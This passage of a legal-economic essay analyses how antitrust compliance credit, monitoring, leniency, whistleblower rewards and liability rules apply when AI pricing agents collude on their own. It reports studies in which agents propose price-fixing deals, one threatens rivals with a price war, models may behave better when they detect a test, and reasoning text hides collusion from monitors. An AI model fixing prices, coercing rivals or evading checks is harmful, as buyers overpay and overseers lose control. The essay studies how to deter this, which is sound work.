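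Wouter Wils, a Commission official, defended the no-credit policy in *Antitrust Compliance Programmes and Optimal Antitrust Enforcement* (2013). He argued that a company with a good programme is already rewarded by avoiding infringements and the resulting fines, and that if companies spend too little on compliance, authorities can raise the fines. In his view, a discount would go only to companies whose programmes had failed. It would also encourage sham programmes, which authorities would have to spend time distinguishing from genuine ones.

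Damien Geradin replied that even a serious programme cannot stop every employee in a large company, so a failure does not prove the programme was worthless. A discount also gives companies a reason to keep looking for violations. Without one, a company that searches its records may mainly create evidence against itself.

In the UK, the CMA can reduce a company's fine by up to 10% under its penalty guidance if the company shows a clear commitment to compliance from the top down and has taken suitable steps to identify and reduce its risks. The US calculation gives a larger reduction, with a programme lowering the bottom of A's range by 25% and the top by 60% if A has no other credits.

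Germany's competition authority gave no credit for compliance programmes until January 2021, when a reform of the Competition Act required it to consider precautions a company had taken before the infringement and improvements made afterwards. The law sets no percentage for the credit. According to the government's explanation of the bill, precautions would normally count as effective if they led the company to discover and report the infringement, but would seldom help if its management had taken part. A could meet both conditions if it reports the emails.

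AI agents weaken one of Wils's objections, because an authority can rerun an agent's decisions with and without the company's controls, much as an expert could test C's agent with and without A's email. The authority can then easily identify a control that makes no difference, whatever is written about it in the handbook. His point about fines is harder to answer. If A loses more from a cartel than it gains, it already has a reason to control its AI agent, and a discount is useful mainly where A expects that nobody would otherwise find out about the cartel.

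### What an effective programme needs to contain

The US guidelines require a programme that is "generally effective" at preventing and detecting crime. A programme can still qualify if it failed to prevent the offence in question. The company must assess its risks, set standards, train people, monitor compliance, and respond when something goes wrong. Its controls must also be reasonably capable of reducing the chance of crime. The guidelines require a company whose sales staff have some freedom to set prices to have procedures against price fixing. A company whose software has the same freedom would struggle to argue that it needs none.

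Some of these duties have to be adapted for AI agents. Companies must train their staff, but an AI agent gets company policy only from its prompt. Companies must also make reasonable efforts to keep people with a record of illegal conduct out of positions of authority. The nearest equivalent for software is to check published tests before choosing a model. Giving a model known to propose cartels control of prices and an email account is arguably comparable to hiring a salesman convicted of price fixing.

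Smaller companies can meet the requirements less formally. That allowance matters more now that a shop with five employees can have an AI agent set its prices, though such a shop would probably rely on its vendor for most of the controls.

#### Bans in the prompt

The easiest control to adopt is an instruction not to collude, but the evidence that it works is poor. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports tests on a small open model, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, in the two-seller market that most of these experiments use. The sellers could see each other's past prices but could not send messages. The researchers started them near the competitive price of $1.47 and ran each set-up 20 times for 300 periods. The profit score is again 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price of $1.93.

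| Instruction or control | Average price | Above the competitive price | Profit score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise long-run profit | $1.67 | 13% | 0.44 |
| The same, and collude | $1.78 | 21% | 0.61 |
| The same, and avoid collusion | $1.90 | 29% | 0.19 |
| Avoid collusion, with a definition of a cartel | $2.07 | 40% | 0.01 |
| Maximise profit, told that behaviour and reasoning will be monitored | $1.57 | 6% | 0.28 |
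| Maximise profit, with fines set by another AI agent | $1.64 | 11% | 0.39 |

Sellers told to avoid collusion charged more than sellers told to collude. Their prices rose so far that they lost customers, and the profit score fell by more than half. A compliance officer who looked only at profits would have thought the ban had worked. The researchers suspect that the extra text confused the model. The results fit that explanation better than disobedience, because when the prompt included the definition of a cartel, the average price exceeded even the monopoly price.

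The same paper reports that bans worked better on GPT-5.4, a much larger model. An owner therefore cannot know whether a ban will work without testing it on the model it uses. The test also concerned silent collusion, which is harder to define in a ban than emailing a competitor. A model can follow the instruction "Do not contact competitors about prices" without working out what a competitive price would be.

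Another experiment gave a similar result for bans. In *Institutional AI* (2026), Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues had AI agents choose how much to produce, which also affects prices. They tested a written ban on collusion and, separately, a system that monitored and penalised the agents. The ban brought no reliable improvement, while monitoring and penalties reduced severe collusion from 50% of runs to about 6%. The fines in the DeepSeek test had achieved much less, so the result may depend on the market, the models or how the penalties work. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* notes that profits stayed above the competitive level in both experiments.

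#### Warnings about monitoring

Telling the DeepSeek sellers that someone would monitor both their behaviour and their reasoning cut the overcharge from 13% to 6%. The researchers call the effects of such warnings marginal, which seems a little harsh for one that removed about half of the overcharge. But a warning about reasoning alone did not lower prices, and with so many variants in the experiment, one good result may be luck. A warning is also easy to add, so it should not earn much credit by itself, particularly if nobody does the monitoring.

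#### Restricted channels and data

A could have prevented its own violation by blocking email from its AI agent to competitors, or by giving the agent no email account. Unlike a ban, a block works even if the model ignores its instructions. The owner has to keep the list of blocked addresses up to date and cover other routes, such as web forms, shared marketplaces and AI agents that write under human names.

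Blocking messages does not guarantee competitive prices. In Anthropic's game, the sellers kept matching prices after they lost their private channel. The block should still earn compliance credit, because the programme is meant to prevent crimes and silent price matching is usually not a crime. An owner that also wants to protect buyers could limit how much of its rivals' price history the AI agent sees, which reduced the overcharge in the tests by Keppo and colleagues, but an owner should not lose credit for leaving this out.

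#### Testing before deployment

An owner can test an AI agent in a simulated market, using the agent's real prompt and tools. Simulated rivals offer the agent a price floor, and the owner counts how often it accepts or proposes one itself. The owner should also measure prices, given what happened with the DeepSeek ban.

The number of runs limits what such a test can prove. If an AI agent makes no deal in 100 independent runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 3% per run, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, a company using the agent in 20 separate markets, each resembling one run, would have an almost even chance of at least one cartel. Five or ten runs would provide only very weak evidence. Models may also behave better when they detect a test, so the owner should repeat the test with records from its own business. The owner should also repeat it whenever the vendor changes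 the model.

#### Reading the logs

Somebody has to read what the AI agent sends, and how soon they read it affects the fine more than compliance credit does. A's sales at the fixed price were $3 million a month. If A had found the emails after one month and returned to an independent price, affected commerce would have been $3 million instead of $30 million. The base fine would have been $600,000, and even with no credit for the programme, the fine range would have been $600,000 to $1.2 million. Customers would have overpaid A by $300,000 instead of $3 million.

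A reviewer should concentrate on messages and prices, since reasoning text can mislead. In another part of the DeepSeek study, the researchers altered the model's internal calculations as it wrote, to push it towards collusion or competition. The profit score ranged from 0.01 to 0.78, but another copy of the model, asked to judge from the reasoning text whether the seller was colluding, gave a probability of 32% to 34% throughout. Six other models did no better, so a reviewer relying on that text would have had no warning that prices had changed.

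That experiment is an extreme case, because ordinary owners do not tamper with a model's internals. When the researchers instead told the sellers to collude, the reasoning text changed noticeably. So reading that text is still worthwhile, but an owner that reads nothing else has not really monitored its AI agent.

#### Stopping the AI agent and whatever it has influenced

Switching off the AI agent does not end the violation if the $10 price remains. Someone at A would have to set a new price without relying on the deal. They would also have to delete the AI agent's notes on the deal, because a replacement agent may read them and continue it.

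Any other AI agents at A that could read those notes or the emails need the same treatment, and A should test whether they now make or accept similar offers.

### The proposal to certify AI agents

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, the DeepSeek study, mainly argues that AI agents should have to pass a test of their behaviour before they make decisions in real markets, because neither the owner's prompt nor the model's reasoning reliably reveals whether it will collude. Until an AI agent passed, the law would assume that using it implied an intention to collude, and the owner would have to show otherwise.

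The tests would stay off the public internet and change often, so that developers could not train models to pass them. Examiners would judge an AI agent by its prices and profits. Low profits would not be enough without prices near the competitive level, which addresses the problem of the ban that raised prices. Examiners would test the agent against copies of itself, known colluders and known competitors. The certificate would apply to one prompt template, and extra instructions or further training would void it.

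The study offers some evidence that an AI agent could pass. The researchers brought the average price down to $1.49, about 1% above the competitive level, by pushing the model's internal calculations towards competition. The method also worked with three sellers, at other price scales and on larger models from another family. It helped less when only some sellers used it, and it requires access to the model's internals, which an owner renting a model from a commercial developer does not normally have.

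An AI agent might recognise the test and compete only while being tested. The researchers compare this to Volkswagen's diesel cars, which ran more cleanly in emissions tests than on the road. They suggest looking inside the model for signs that it recognises the test, since its written reasoning may not show any.

The assumption of intent goes too far. It would hold the owner of an uncertified AI agent responsible for silent price matching that a human manager may lawfully do. It would also rely on simulations in which the competitive price is known, although nobody knows that price exactly outside a simulation. Tying a certificate to one prompt template is awkward for companies that adjust their instructions every week, while a looser certificate would be weaker evidence about the AI agent actually in use. And A could not learn from a test without messaging whether its AI agent might email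 B.

Certification makes better sense as evidence for compliance credit. An owner that used a certified AI agent, didn't change the agent's settings and read its messages would have a good argument that its compliance programme was effective. Small firms would benefit most, because a vendor could pay for one test for thousands of customers. The certificate should not replace monitoring. An owner that had a certificate but did no monitoring while prices rose would be in much the same position as one whose compliance handbook nobody read.

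### How much credit A deserves

A's claim depends heavily on where it put the ban and how it planned to check for violations. If the ban was only in the staff handbook, A had a compliance programme for its people but almost none for the software that set its prices. Discovering the collusion late does not make up for that. A judge should leave the score at 5, but might choose a figure in the lower half of the range because the monitoring did eventually work.

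If A put the ban in the prompt, tested the AI agent with offers from simulated rivals, and had a schedule for reading the agent's messages, A has a respectable case for the three points. It would still have to explain the ten months. A fault that hid the emails from an otherwise regular review would be a reasonable explanation, since a generally effective programme can still miss something. Scheduling only one review a year would not be reasonable, because the agent could make a deal in an afternoon.

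A also has to fix the programme before sentencing, because under the guidelines a judge must put a convicted company with 50 or more employees on probation if it still has no effective programme by then. Beyond reissuing the handbook, A would need to show that the AI agent now setting its prices cannot write to B or C, or that someone reads what it sends soon enough to stop a deal.

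## Apply leniency when no person knew of the collusion

In month eleven, A has the emails and must decide whether to take them to the authorities. If it reports first, it may avoid a conviction and most of the damages. But authorities designed leniency for conspirators who know they are colluding and fear that another will report first. Until A's monitoring found the emails, nobody at A or B knew of the collusion, so neither had reason to fear that the other would report it.

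Leniency makes the members of a human cartel distrust each other. The first to report escapes punishment, and the others face the full penalty with the first member's evidence against them. Because any member could report at any time, the safest course for each is to report immediately. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) recounts that the truck maker MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing a cartel to the European Commission, which fined other members €2.93 billion in 2016.

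### The US and EU rules

The US policy covers only participants in a criminal conspiracy. The Justice Department's *Criminal Enforcement*, a chapter of its manual for prosecutors, offers Type A leniency to a firm that reports before the Antitrust Division has begun an investigation or heard about the conduct from anyone else. Type B leniency is for a firm that comes later. It must be the first to qualify, the Division must not yet have evidence likely to convict it, and leniency must not be unfair to others. Under either type, the firm must:

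- report promptly once it discovers the illegal activity
- confess as a company, not just through individual employees
- cooperate fully throughout the investigation
- do its best to compensate victims, repair the harm and improve its compliance programme
- have coerced nobody, and clearly not have been the leader or originator.

Type A leniency also protects the firm's current directors, officers and employees if they cooperate. Under Type B, the Division decides whether to protect them.

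The duty to report promptly dates from April 2022. PYMNTS quotes Jonathan Kanter, then head of the Division, warning executives that they could lose leniency by "sitting on their hands" after detecting a crime. In March 2026 the Justice Department issued a single self-reporting policy for corporate crime, but it excludes antitrust, according to A&O Shearman's *U.S. DOJ releases new uniform corporate enforcement policy*. The older conditions therefore still apply to A.

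A firm can use a marker to hold its place in the leniency queue while it investigates. To get one, it must identify itself and the product, describe the general nature of the conduct, and say that it has found some evidence of a criminal antitrust violation. While it holds the marker, nobody else can get one for the same conspiracy.

The European Commission's 2006 Leniency Notice gives immunity from fines to the first firm whose evidence lets the Commission carry out a targeted inspection or prove the infringement. Later firms can earn reduced fines if their evidence adds significant value: 30–50% off for the first, 20–30% for the second and up to 20% for the rest. Applicants must cooperate, preserve the evidence and normally end their part in the cartel immediately. A firm that coerced others to join or stay in the cartel can earn a reduction but not immunity. The Notice does not deny immunity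 to a firm that led or started the cartel but coerced nobody, which matters a good deal to A.

### Evidence that leniency works

Nobody knows how many cartels escape detection, so researchers have to infer leniency's effect from the ones authorities find. Nathan Miller's *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (2009) examined US cases before and after the Justice Department strengthened its policy in 1993. Discoveries rose at first and then fell below their earlier level, as we would expect if leniency exposes existing cartels and then discourages new ones. Miller estimated that the detection rate rose by about 62% and the rate of cartel formation fell by about 59%.

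A fall in discoveries could also mean that the surviving cartels had become better at hiding. Steffen Brenner's 2009 study of the first EU programme found that investigations became shorter, but found no clear sign that the programme destabilised cartels. Massimo Motta and Michele Polo pointed out in 2003 that leniency can also make joining a cartel less risky for a firm that expects to be able to report it later.

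Laboratory experiments avoid the problem of hidden cartels because the researcher sees every cartel. Most find that leniency leads to fewer cartels, more reports and lower prices. In *Trust, Leniency, and Deterrence* (2015), Maria Bigoni and colleagues tested why. When the first player to report got immunity, high fines strongly deterred cartels even if the authority had no chance of finding them by itself, because players mainly feared being reported by one another.

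*Swimming in Dark Water* (2026), a study of bid rigging, adds that inside information can expose sophisticated cartels that statistical tests miss. But insiders often know only part of what happened because they attended only some of the meetings. An AI agent's message log may be much more complete than an insider's account.

All these studies concern people who knew they were colluding. The laboratory result is the most worrying for cases like A's, because most of the effect there came from fear, which people who didn't know of the collusion wouldn't have felt.

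### When A discovered the collusion

A's duty to report promptly could start when its AI agent sent the first email, when monitoring software flagged it, or when a lawyer read it. If the first date counts, A is ten months late and has lost its chance of US leniency.

The first date would be wrong even if a court attributed the AI agent's knowledge to A. A sales manager who fixes prices knows about the cartel from the start, and his knowledge can make the firm guilty, but the firm can still qualify for leniency when it finds out what he did. In its published FAQ, the Antitrust Division generally dates discovery from when the board or the company's lawyers, in-house or outside, first learned of the conduct, so a message in a log that nobody has opened does not count as discovery.

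An automated alert is harder to classify. Suppose A's monitoring software had flagged the emails in month five and the alert had sat in an engineer's inbox until month eleven. Under the Division's definition, A would have discovered nothing until its lawyers heard about the emails. But a firm could then delay discovery indefinitely by keeping its alerts away from its lawyers, which is the behaviour Kanter warned about. The Division could prevent this by treating an alert as discovery once the firm has had a reasonable time to read it, perhaps a few working days for a message that mentions a competitor and a price. A firm that receives thousands of false alarms would need longer, but it should have to show that it was working through them.

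A's lawyers should ask for a marker almost immediately after reading the emails, because the emails already identify the conduct and the product. If they waited for an expert to explain why the AI agent colluded, A would risk losing its place in the queue and its claim to have reported promptly.

### Whether A was the originator

A's AI agent wrote first, chose the $10 price and approached both rivals, so A looks like the originator. The US policy grants leniency only to a firm that "clearly" was not the originator.

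The Division has read this condition more generously than its wording suggests. According to its published answers, the condition excludes only a firm that was clearly the single organiser or ringleader. If two firms both played a decisive part, either may qualify. B's acceptance was decisive, since there would have been no agreement without it. But B only answered a proposal, so A could not be confident that this argument would succeed.

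A could also argue that only a person can originate a conspiracy. This has some appeal, because which AI agent writes first may depend on which model each firm happened to rent. The vending-machine runs in which only Claude Fable 5 proposed fixing prices suggest this.

Barring A would also defeat the purpose of the policy. A is the only firm that monitored its AI agent well enough to find the emails. If it cannot get leniency, its lawyers may advise it to end the arrangement quietly, and B may never look. The Division would do better to apply the bar only where a person at the firm told the AI agent to propose the deal, or knew of the proposal and let it stand. Under that rule, a firm could choose a model known to propose cartels and still be eligible for leniency. But the Division could take that choice into account when it judges whether the firm has improved its compliance programme, since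 replacing the model would be an obvious improvement.

Coercion is a greater danger to an owner because it rules out immunity in both systems. Claude Opus 4.8 threatened rivals with a price war in some of its vending runs. If A's AI agent had written that it would sell at $6 until B returned to $10, the European Commission could treat that as coercing B to stay in the cartel, even if no one at A had approved the message. A should read the whole correspondence before assuming that it can get immunity in Europe.

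### What replaces the testimony of employees

Prosecutors usually rely on a leniency applicant's employees to explain what happened in meetings and what code words meant. None of A's employees was present when the AI agents colluded. They can say how they configured A's agent and when they found the emails, but they know no more than the investigator about why the agent proposed $10.

The emails replace much of this testimony. A can replace the rest by preserving the AI agent so that the authorities can run experiments on it. This requires keeping everything an expert would need to rerun the decision, as in the test suggested for C. A has to move quickly because a vendor may retire the model. It also has to copy the agent's notes before deleting them from the system that will set A's next prices.

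Asking the AI agent to explain itself would be a poor substitute. Idowu and colleagues warn that reports from AI systems can be opaque summaries or claims that are hard to verify. An agent asked in month eleven why it wrote an email in month one may give a plausible explanation unrelated to the original decision.

The Division also demands a confession that is "truly a corporate act." A's board can admit that its software made a deal with B, but if it also says that nobody knew, it may be describing a civil violation rather than a crime.

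### What leniency does to the damages

Without leniency, A and B are each liable for the full $15 million. The Antitrust Criminal Penalty Enhancement and Reform Act (ACPERA), a 2004 US statute, caps the damages a successful leniency applicant owes at the actual damages attributable to its own sales of the affected product. For A, that cap is $3 million, and B remains liable for the rest.

The table adds the fines calculated for firms with no compliance credit. Its first row assumes that A and B have agreed to share the damages in proportion to their sales.

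| Firm that gets leniency | A's damages | A's fine | B's damages | B's fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $9m | $6m to $12m | $6m | $4m to $8m |
| A | $3m | None | $12m | $4m to $8m |
| B | $13m | $6m to $12m | $2m | None |

The cap applies only if a judge finds that A gave the plaintiffs satisfactory cooperation, including a full account of the facts, all relevant documents and help in securing interviews and testimony from the people the agreement covers. Those "cooperating individuals" are current or former directors, officers and employees, so the AI agent is not among them. According to Chambers' *Antitrust Litigation 2025* (2025), courts have not defined satisfactory cooperation precisely. A would be wise to give the plaintiffs the same chance to rerun its AI agent that it gives the prosecutors. The plaintiffs can still recover their legal costs and interest where the ordinary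 rules allow it, and the cap does not apply to a state suing over its own losses.

ACPERA protects only firms with a leniency agreement, and leniency is for criminal conspiracies. If nobody at A knew of the deal and a court would not count what the AI agent knew, A may have committed no crime during the ten months. It would then not need immunity from prosecution, but it might also be unable to get the cap. A firm whose sales director arranged the same cartel could report it and owe $3 million, while A could owe up to $15 million because none of its staff knew of the deal.

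A's lawyers might therefore have to argue that the company may have committed a crime. The emails could be enough for a marker, which requires only some evidence of a criminal violation, because they look like price fixing on any reading. The Division could still refuse a leniency agreement if it concluded that nobody had the necessary knowledge. Congress could remove this anomaly by extending the cap to firms that promptly report a civil violation and compensate their customers.

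The same uncertainty could help a firm that reports late. Type B leniency remains available until the Division has evidence likely to convict the applicant. If C handed over the emails, the Division would know what the AI agents had agreed but might still lack proof that firm A had a guilty mind, so A could still use Type B. A could not do so if firm B had handed over the emails and already qualified for leniency.

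European law avoids most of this. The Commission can fine a negligent firm, so immunity is worth having even if no person knew of the collusion. Courts do not triple damages, and under a 2014 directive a firm with immunity is liable mainly to its own customers. It has to compensate other victims only if they cannot recover in full from the rest of the cartel.

### When nobody fears betrayal

Leniency had no effect on the people at A for ten months. They did not wonder whether B would report the collusion, because they did not know about it. If deterrence in real cartels depends on distrust as much as it did in the Bigoni experiment, leniency lacks most of its usual deterrent effect on uninstructed collusion until somebody discovers it.

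The distrust appears once A has the emails, because A cannot tell whether B reads its own AI agent's messages and might be about to report. If A reports first, it pays $3 million. If it says nothing and B reports, it could pay between $19 million and $25 million in damages and fines. On these figures, A should expect to lose less by reporting if it thinks the chance of B reporting is higher than about 12% to 16%. This assumes that prosecutors could convict A. If they could not, A would face only the $13 million in damages, and the chance would have to be above 23%.

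Leniency therefore gives A a strong reason to report what it has found. It also gives B some reason to start looking, because B could owe $12 million in damages and a fine if A reports first. But that reason applies only if B thinks A might be looking too. If neither firm expects the other to read its own logs, the collusion can continue for as long as the software runs. Leniency in such a market mainly rewards discovery, and something else has to make discovery likely.

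#### The rival that refused

C could have reported the collusion in the first month, since it had A's email and its own refusal on file. In the United States, C probably needs no leniency, because it has a good argument that it never joined the agreement. It also earned an extra $1 million by matching the $10 price, so it has little reason to report. C has more reason in the EU, where reporting the email would help rebut the presumption that it used A's information. But somebody at C has to read the email first. C could easily ensure that by instructing its AI agent to forward any message from a competitor to a named person.

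#### Rewards for individuals

Since July 2025, the Antitrust Division has offered money to individual whistleblowers. The Justice Department's *Whistleblower Rewards Program* explains that the Division may, at its discretion, give a share of a criminal fine or other recovery of at least $1 million to a person whose original information led to it. The share is presumptively 15–30%. If A paid a fine of $6 million to $12 million, the reward could range from $900,000 to $3.6 million.

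The Division made its first whistleblower payment in January 2026. According to the Justice Department's *Antitrust Division and U.S. Postal Service Make First-Ever Whistleblower Payment*, the whistleblower received $1 million for information about EBLOCK, an online used-car auction company that agreed to pay a $3.28 million fine. Employees at a business EBLOCK had bought had been rigging bids with another firm, and the conspirators had commissioned software to place fake bids automatically. A senior official said that the race for leniency "is faster now" because employees can report to the Division before their companies do.

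That means someone A doesn't know about could report first. The analyst who reviews A's logs did nothing wrong and may be the first person to read the emails. If the analyst goes to the Division before A does, A loses its chance of Type A leniency and has to try for Type B. An analyst who wants a reward has reason to report before the company's lawyers explain the emails, because information from privileged communications with lawyers does not qualify, according to Mondaq.

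Even a participant in collusion can claim a whistleblower reward. Gibson Dunn's *DOJ Antitrust Division Announces New Whistleblower Reward Program* (2025) explains that the programme excludes only those who coerced others or were "clearly the leader or originator". The leniency policy requires that the applicant clearly not be the originator, so someone whose role is unclear could qualify for a reward but not for leniency. A manager at A who read the emails in month eleven and left the price alone could seek both a reward and individual leniency. *Requirements of the Individual Leniency Program* describes the resulting friction between a company and its culpable employees as intentional. Before month eleven, A had no culpable employees, so the policy could not create this friction.

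The reward's main weakness in a case like this is the $1 million threshold. If the analyst had caught the emails after one month, A's fine could have been as low as $600,000 and B's as low as $400,000. Each would fall below the threshold, though together they would reach it. Foley & Lardner's *Department of Justice Launches Program to Reward Antitrust Whistleblowers* notes that it is unclear whether the Division may add several firms' fines together. An analyst who knows this might do better to let the collusion run for a few more months, though buyers need it reported early. In October, the Justice Department (2026) announced a new programme for fraud that pays an up-front award for tips that lead to criminal charges. A similar award for antitrust would make early reporting more attractive, provided that its size did not depend on how long the collusion had lasted.

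The antitrust programme also nominally covers only crimes that affect the US Postal Service, which helps to run it. In *Check Is in the Mail* (2026), Arnold & Porter expects the agencies to read that requirement liberally. In the EBLOCK case, the conspirators sent documents by post. A's AI agent sent only emails, but A sells its product online, and sending the orders by post might be enough to meet the requirement.

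#### Vendors and developers

A vendor that runs pricing agents for both A and B can see the whole exchange on its own servers. It could detect the deal long before either owner does, but it would lose two customers by reporting them. According to Morrison Foerster's *Show Them the Money*, only individuals are eligible for a reward, so the vendor cannot collect one, though a support engineer who reads the messages can.

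If the vendor learns of the floor and keeps running the service, it may become part of the conspiracy and liable for $15 million. It would then have more reason to report than A does. ACPERA caps a leniency applicant's damages based on the applicant's own sales of the affected product, and the vendor sells none. Read literally, the statute could reduce its damages from $15 million to nothing, although the Division would still expect it to do its best to compensate the victims.

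A developer usually has no such liability and may see only one side of the correspondence. It may also have promised not to keep or read its customers' messages, often for good privacy reasons. Its staff could notice during testing that a model tends to propose cartels, but that is information about a product, not a particular crime. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) proposes a central office to receive and pay for tips about the AI industry, which might be a better place to report such findings. The paper also cautions that only a few empirical studies of whistleblowing exist, so forecasts of how many people would come forward are mostly guesswork.

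### Whether AI agents could report each other

The risk of being reported might deter AI agents even when it cannot deter their owners. In one run, Claude Opus 4.8 considered whether somebody might report its collusion before it went ahead. If a model's training data includes accounts of cartel members confessing, the model might hesitate to trust a rival's AI agent for the same reasons a sales manager would.

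Idowu and colleagues suggest building on this with leniency for the software itself. The first AI agent to break with the others and hand over its logs would escape a penalty, such as losing access to a marketplace, and agents that reported later would receive less leniency. The researchers note that this could fail if an AI agent filed false reports against competitors or agreed with them to take turns colluding and reporting, or if an owner erased the agent's record by resetting it. *Breaking the Secret* (2026) addresses false reports in a scheme for groups of AI-controlled machines. It requires an anonymous deposit with every report, which the AI agent forfeits if the report proves invalid.

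A more basic difficulty is that some AI agents may have no agreement to report, in which case offering immunity for reporting one does nothing. A program that has learned from experience to keep prices high may have no internal representation of a deal. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) points out that high prices alone cannot show whether one seller would punish another for cutting its price. The sellers might instead have misread their market, which would call for a different remedy.

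The economist Soumen Banerjee has proposed a version of leniency that does not require awareness of wrongdoing. As Idowu and colleagues describe it, the first seller to cut its price gets a revenue guarantee that pays out only if the others cut their prices to punish it. In Harrington's example, a seller that undercut its rival earned 10 over three periods instead of 12, because punishment reduced its profit to 2 in each of the last two periods. If the guarantee raised each 2 back to 4, the seller would earn 14, more than the 12 it would earn without undercutting. The rival would gain nothing by punishing, so in theory nobody would have to pay the guarantee. In a real market, however, someone would have to distinguish punishment from ordinary price cuts and promise to fund the guarantee in case the theory was wrong.

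No published experiment appears to have given language-model agents a leniency option. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) comes closest. It put two sellers running on DeepSeek-V3.1 into the usual simulated market. When the sellers were simply told to maximise long-run profit, prices ended above the competitive level in 76% of the 21 runs. A warning in the prompt lowered prices, but they stayed above that level. Deducting expected damages from the sellers' profits brought prices close to the competitive level, and adding another active seller had the largest effect.

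Garra's sellers responded to a penalty that appeared in their profit figures, so it would be straightforward to add a button that lets one of them escape the penalty by reporting the collusion. The most informative test would follow Bigoni and colleagues and set the authority's chance of detecting collusion to zero. If prices still fell, the AI agents would have to be responding to the risk of being reported by a rival. The sellers should also have a private channel, as in the vending-machine tests, because Garra's sellers could not communicate and so had no agreement to report.

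## Choose penalties by the oversight they induce

Leniency gives A a reason to report the emails once it has found them, but it gives B little reason to open its own logs. The choice of penalty can give B that reason or take it away. A legislator or enforcer comparing rules can therefore ask whether a profit-seeking owner would keep logs under each rule, whether anyone would read them, and how many pricing agents the owner would run.

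Economists usually begin with strict liability, under which a firm pays for the harm its business causes whatever precautions it took. The *Hilton* rule is close to this. Arlen and Kraakman (1997) explain in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* why the firm should pay as well as the employee at fault. Employees seldom have enough money to cover the harm they can do through a large company, and a small chance of a heavy penalty does little to deter some of them. Catching and punishing them is also expensive for governments, and the firm can often do it more cheaply. An AI agent has no money at all, so the case for making its owner pay is even stronger.

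Strict liability also makes the firm count expected harm as a business cost, so the firm has less reason to deploy an AI agent that costs buyers more than it is worth to the firm. It leaves the choice of precautions to the firm, which usually understands its business better than a judge does.

### Why a liable firm may prefer not to know

Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, identified a flaw in this reasoning. Monitoring lowers a firm's expected penalties by preventing some violations, but raises them by exposing the violations that still occur. If the second effect is larger, a strictly liable firm saves money by not monitoring.

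In an example from Arlen and Kraakman, a firm's employees commit five offences if nobody monitors them and three if somebody does. The authorities detect one offence in five without monitoring and one in two with it. The firm therefore expects to be fined for one offence if it doesn't monitor and for one and a half if it does, so monitoring costs it more in fines however large the fine is.

A hypothetical owner with one AI agent faces the same choice. Without monitoring, the agent has a 20% chance of colluding each year, and the authorities catch 10% of such collusion. An owner who is caught pays $20 million in fines and damages, so not monitoring costs 20% × 10% × $20 million, or $0.4 million a year on average. Monitoring costs $0.3 million a year. It halves the chance of collusion to 10% but raises the chance of detection to 50%, because somebody has now read the messages. The expected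 penalty rises to $1 million and the total cost to $1.3 million, so the owner chooses not to monitor.

Raising the penalty gives the owner more reason to look away. At $40 million, looking away costs $0.8 million and monitoring costs $2.3 million. Cheaper software would not fix this, since even free monitoring would leave the owner $0.6 million worse off at the original $20 million penalty. Monitoring makes detection five times as likely, so it would have to prevent more than four-fifths of collusion to lower the expected sanction.

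### A lower sanction for firms that look and report

Arlen and Kraakman propose combining strict liability with a duty to monitor, investigate and report. A firm pays a sanction even if it fulfils the duty, but a much higher one if it neglects the duty.

Suppose the hypothetical owner would pay a $2 million sanction if it monitored and reported, and $40 million otherwise. Monitoring now costs $0.3 million plus an expected sanction of $0.1 million, or $0.4 million in total. Not monitoring costs $0.8 million, so the owner monitors.

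The owner also has to be willing to report what it finds. This is a separate decision because the harm has already happened. Under a flat $20 million sanction, reporting would turn a chance of paying $20 million into a certainty. Under the combined rule, the owner is better off reporting if it thinks the authorities have more than a 5% chance of finding out anyway.

These figures leave out the owner's earnings from collusion. If each episode earns the owner $3 million, the average yearly earnings are $0.6 million with looking away and $0.3 million with monitoring. The owner then has a net loss of $0.2 million from looking away and $0.1 million from monitoring. The owner still monitors, but would stop if monitoring cost more than $0.4 million.

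Another problem with the $2 million figure is that an owner that reports a cartel pays $2 million but keeps the $3 million it earned. Arlen and Kraakman would set the lower sanction at the harm divided by the chance of detection. If the harm is the $3 million overcharge and the chance is 50%, the sanction is $6 million, and a monitoring owner no longer profits from collusion on average. But raising the lower sanction weakens the owner's incentive to monitor and report. The high sanction would have to exceed $45 million to keep the owner monitoring, and $60 million to make it report a cartel that the authorities had only a 10% chance of finding.

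| Sanction | Gain from collusion | Net yearly cost of looking away | Net yearly cost of monitoring | Owner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20m for every firm | None | $0.4m | $1.3m | Look away |
| $2m if it monitors and reports, otherwise $40m | None | $0.8m | $0.4m | Monitor |
| $20m for every firm | $3m | $0.2m profit | $1.0m | Look away |
| $2m if it monitors and reports, otherwise $40m | $3m | $0.2m | $0.1m | Monitor |
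| $6m if it monitors and reports, otherwise $60m | $3m | $0.6m | $0.3m | Monitor |

US law already contains parts of a combined rule, but they may be too weak. Compliance credit lowered A's fine range by 25% to 60%. With a $20 million sanction, the hypothetical owner would save money by monitoring only if the reduction exceeded 90%, even if it gained nothing from collusion. Arlen and Kraakman likewise concluded that the federal sentencing guidelines gave companies too little reason to monitor, investigate and report.

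Leniency offers a much bigger reduction. A would pay $3 million if it reported first, and at most $25 million in damages and fines if B did. With those amounts, A's $3 million gain and the invented probabilities, looking away would earn A $100,000 a year on average, and monitoring would cost it $150,000. A would choose to monitor only if it could do so for less than $50,000 a year. Even that figure overstates how strongly the current law encourages monitoring, because it assumes that A would always report first and qualify for leniency.

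Nobody knows the real probabilities, so none of these totals should go into a statute. But the arithmetic shows that even a severe penalty can discourage oversight, and that the gap between the two sanctions matters more than the size of either.

### What changes with AI agents

Arlen and Kraakman were writing about human employees, and part of their argument depends on what those employees believe. A broker cannot tell whether anyone reviews the recordings of his calls. If he realises that a strictly liable firm has little reason to pay for reviews, he may ignore its warnings. A legal duty to monitor makes the warnings believable. *Battle for our Souls* (Arlen and Kornhauser, 2022) adds that the law can deter people by expressing social condemnation as well as by imposing penalties.

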